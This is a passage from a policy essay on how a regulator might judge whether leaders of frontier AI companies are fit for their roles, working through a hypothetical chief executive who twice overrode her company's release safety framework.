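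FINRA itself goes much further. It registers individual brokers, makes them pass examinations and can bar them from the industry. A broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. An AI body closely modelled on FINRA would have power over individuals from the start.

An industry body could pay well enough to attract people who understand the models, and it could compare companies with one another, as INPO did for nuclear plants. But the companies could also capture it, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each would supply a large part of its budget. Reviewers who hoped to work for one of them might hesitate to find its founder unfit. Companies could also use the review against their rivals, since getting a competitor's chief executive rejected might be worth billions.

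A government ministry would be less dependent on the companies but more exposed to politics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests what could happen if a minister could also reject the company's chief executive. An independent regulator with its own budget and fixed terms for its members seems the least bad choice for decisions about individuals. Its independence would depend on whether the government could dismiss its members at will. It would also struggle to match the salaries of the people it judged.

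An industry body could run technical tests and establish what happened, while the independent regulator decided what the findings meant for a person's suitability. The regulator's officials would then not need to be leading engineers, and the engineers would not have to decide whether someone keeps a job.

Whoever decides should give written reasons that identify the decisions at issue and state what the leader knew at the time and what a reasonable leader would have done. Some of the evidence could help an attacker or a competitor, so the regulator might need to put it in a confidential annex that the leader's lawyers and the appeal tribunal can read.

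Appeals make a difference in practice. Latham & Watkins note that the UK tribunal has lately tended to uphold the FCA's decisions but has repeatedly reduced its penalties, and called one fine "arbitrary". Appeals are also slow. Staley waited about twenty months for his result, and an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. The law would therefore have to specify who may approve releases during an appeal. Leaving that power with the challenged executive would defeat the purpose of the review, while suspending it automatically would let officials take it away just by opening a case. Temporarily requiring a second signature would harm an innocent executive much less than suspension.

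The burden of proof should probably depend on what is at stake. For a new appointment, it is defensible to make the company show that its candidate is suitable, since nobody has a right to run a frontier developer. To remove a leader already in the job, the regulator should have to prove the facts, such as that the leader released a model that had failed a test. It is then reasonable to expect the leader to explain the decision.

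### A chief executive who overrode the rules twice

Imagine a chief executive who founded her company and controls 55% of its votes. She is honest, and her engineers regard her as one of the best in the field. The company has released twelve models under its published safety framework, and she has overridden the framework's conditions twice.

In February the framework required an outside laboratory to repeat a test of whether a model could help with biological weapons. The laboratory was three weeks late, so she relied on the company's own result and released the model. The laboratory later confirmed that result. In August another model scored above the company's limit on a hacking test. The head of safety advised her to wait, but she thought the test was faulty, wrote two pages explaining why, and released the model. Nobody has found any harm from either release, and she told the regulator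 about both.

The February decision looks worse, although it turned out well. She skipped a check because it was inconvenient, and could not have known that the laboratory would agree. In August she considered a warning and rejected it for stated reasons, which good leaders sometimes have to do. A reviewer would want to know whether those reasons were sound. The reviewer would also want to know whether she had ever written two pages doubting a test that a model had passed, because someone who finds faults only in unwelcome results is probably not weighing evidence fairly.

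Nothing would happen under the first design, because she already has the job. If she had to seek approval again, a regulator that counted doubt against her might refuse it. She could then use her votes to choose the successor, who might be less able and would know to please her.

Under the second design, the regulator would open a file after the February override and carry out a full reassessment after the August one. It would have her two pages, the test results, the head of safety's advice and ten other releases for comparison. This is far better evidence than an interview could provide, though two decisions are too few to establish how she generally judges risk.

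A collective test would focus on what the other directors did. If they discussed the August result before the release and agreed with her, the board might pass. If they read about it afterwards, the board has failed as a check on her, however many safety experts it has. New directors might do better, but only if she could not dismiss them.

Named duties would give the clearest answer for February. The company broke a legally binding condition, she was responsible, and waiting three weeks was a reasonable step that she did not take. The answer for August would depend on the framework's wording. If it allowed the chief executive to override a result with written reasons, she broke no rule. Under New York's current law, only the company would pay a penalty in either case.

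The most sensible response would combine the second design with a change to the organisation. The regulator would let her stay but take away her power to override a release condition on her own. Any override would need consent from the head of safety or a board committee, and she could not dismiss either without the regulator's approval. The company would keep an exceptional engineer, and the regulator would not have to decide whether she has good judgment. She might object that a committee will be slower and less well informed than she is, and she would be right about some releases.

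If she then released a model without the second signature, the regulator would have a much simpler case. She would have disobeyed a lawful order that applied directly to her job, which is already a reason to remove someone in suitability reviews.
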